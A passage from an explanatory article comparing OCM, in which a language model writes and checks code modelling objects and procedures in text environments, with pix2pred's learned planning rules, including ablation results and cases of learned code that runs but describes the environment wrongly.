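2. **Reflect.** After the task, the model reviews the record and plans changes to the code, citing evidence such as a reward or the response to an invalid action.
3. **Update.** It writes the new code and replaces anything that the record contradicts.
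4. **Check.** A program loads the code and runs a small test in every procedure. If something fails, the model can try to repair it, with up to three attempts.

OCM uses a language model instead of the intersection rule. The model reads one task's record at a time and writes conditions that might explain the result. OCM instructs it that failed tasks are especially useful for finding preconditions. For example, if opening the fridge failed with a bowl in the gripper and worked after the agent put the bowl down, the model might infer that the gripper must be free. It can use common sense to reject light-on without a record of a fridge being opened in the dark, but it can also reject a real precondition that seems irrelevant.

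### Results in three text environments

Li and colleagues tested OCM on 149 tasks in ScienceWorld (a simulator of simple science experiments), 134 household tasks in the text version of ALFWorld, and 117 tasks in PlanCraft. The comparison methods included ReAct, Reflexion, and several that store lessons or procedures from earlier tasks. All used the same language model.

OCM had the best average rank across the three environments and the fewest invalid actions in ScienceWorld and PlanCraft, but some other methods did better in ALFWorld. The researchers suggest that ordinary household routines are easy to summarise as written lessons, while code helps more when a task depends on exact mechanisms such as recipes.

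They also removed parts of the system on PlanCraft.

| Version | Tasks solved | Average steps | Invalid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 49.6% | 8.8 | 3 |
| Without object knowledge | 44.4% | 9.5 | 6 |
| Without procedures | 45.3% | 9.7 | 33 |
| Without checking | 39.3% | 6.5 | 4 |

The agent completed six fewer tasks without the object classes and five fewer without the procedures, differences small enough to be due to chance. Removing the procedures had a much clearer effect on invalid actions, which rose from 3 to 33. This suggests that knowing an object's properties doesn't tell the agent how to phrase or order its actions.

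Without the check, the agent succeeded on 12 fewer tasks, the largest drop. Faulty code stays in the collection and can mislead the agent in every later task. The agent also took the fewest steps without the check, perhaps because it gave up too readily; PlanCraft includes impossible recipes and lets the agent end a task by declaring it impossible.

One comparison method, WorldCoder, writes a program that predicts the result of each action. The researchers had to adapt it because the original couldn't reliably learn such a program from these environments. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) finds that methods like WorldCoder learn quickly when someone supplies the symbols but fall short when the symbols and the goal are unknown. OCM has an easier starting point because its text observations already name the objects and its prompt gives the format of each action.

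### Code that runs but is wrong

Li and colleagues acknowledge that code can pass OCM's check and still describe the environment incorrectly, because the check only confirms that the code runs and passes tests that the model itself wrote.

In ScienceWorld, OCM learned a function that returns a substance's temperature. If there is no reading, the function assumes 250 °C for a liquid and 10 °C for a solid, so it would treat an unmeasured glass of water as being at 250 °C. Another learned function treats a container as open unless the agent has recorded that it is closed, which is the opposite of PDDL's closed-world assumption. Both defaults may come from the prompt's instruction to use simple default values so that the tests can run without the environment.

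The agent used this code successfully in one task, measuring an unknown substance's melting point and choosing a blue box if it was above 200 °C. The code's steps were to use the thermometer, compare the result with the threshold and pick a box. The agent heated the substance, read 390 °C and correctly chose the blue box, while all seven comparison methods failed. The invented temperatures didn't affect the result because the agent had an actual reading.

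pix2pred has a stronger check during learning, because a planner has to solve the training tasks with the learned rules. That exposes a missing `cooked` predicate, but not the plastic-cup rule, which fits every demonstration.

### Too strict or too loose

An unnecessary precondition makes pix2pred's planner miss plans that would work, so it may find a longer plan or none at all. Yidou-Weng and colleagues' hand-written constraints had the same effect when they rejected correct plans. In OCM, the language model can ignore an unnecessary rule in the code, because the rule is only advice.

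If a rule is missing a precondition, the robot attempts actions that cannot work. OCM can learn from the resulting error message, but pix2pred learns only from its fixed set of demonstrations, so it would make the same mistake in the next task. With a physical robot, the attempt might also break something, which is a good reason to prefer rules that are too strict rather than too loose.

pix2pred's rules can also be too loose if wrong labels have removed a true precondition. OCM can err in either direction from the start, because a language model decides which conditions to write down.

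### Rules for other objects

pix2pred's rules contain variables, so a rule learned on one patty applies to any number of patties. This is why it can plan for six burgers after seeing mostly single ones. The robot also made juice from a pear, a fruit that didn't appear in the demonstrations, in a kitchen it had never seen.

The rules carry over less well to other types of object. One published set of 17 rules for Combo Burger includes three for picking things up from the ground, which are identical except that one applies to patties, one to top buns and one to lettuce. None covers cheese, so the planner couldn't make a plan that involved picking up cheese from the ground, even though the robot's picking skill works on any item. Similarly, the coffee rules depend on the number of cups, with separate versions for lifting the jug when one or two cups are on the table.

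OCM can share rules between types through inheritance, the way programmers let one class reuse another's code. Its container class can cover both a cupboard and an oven. Its melting-point procedure takes the substance, the boxes and the threshold as inputs, so it also worked for a substance the agent hadn't encountered. But much of what OCM learns is narrower. Its class for pink terracotta records one recipe, with no general rule that would also cover blue dye.
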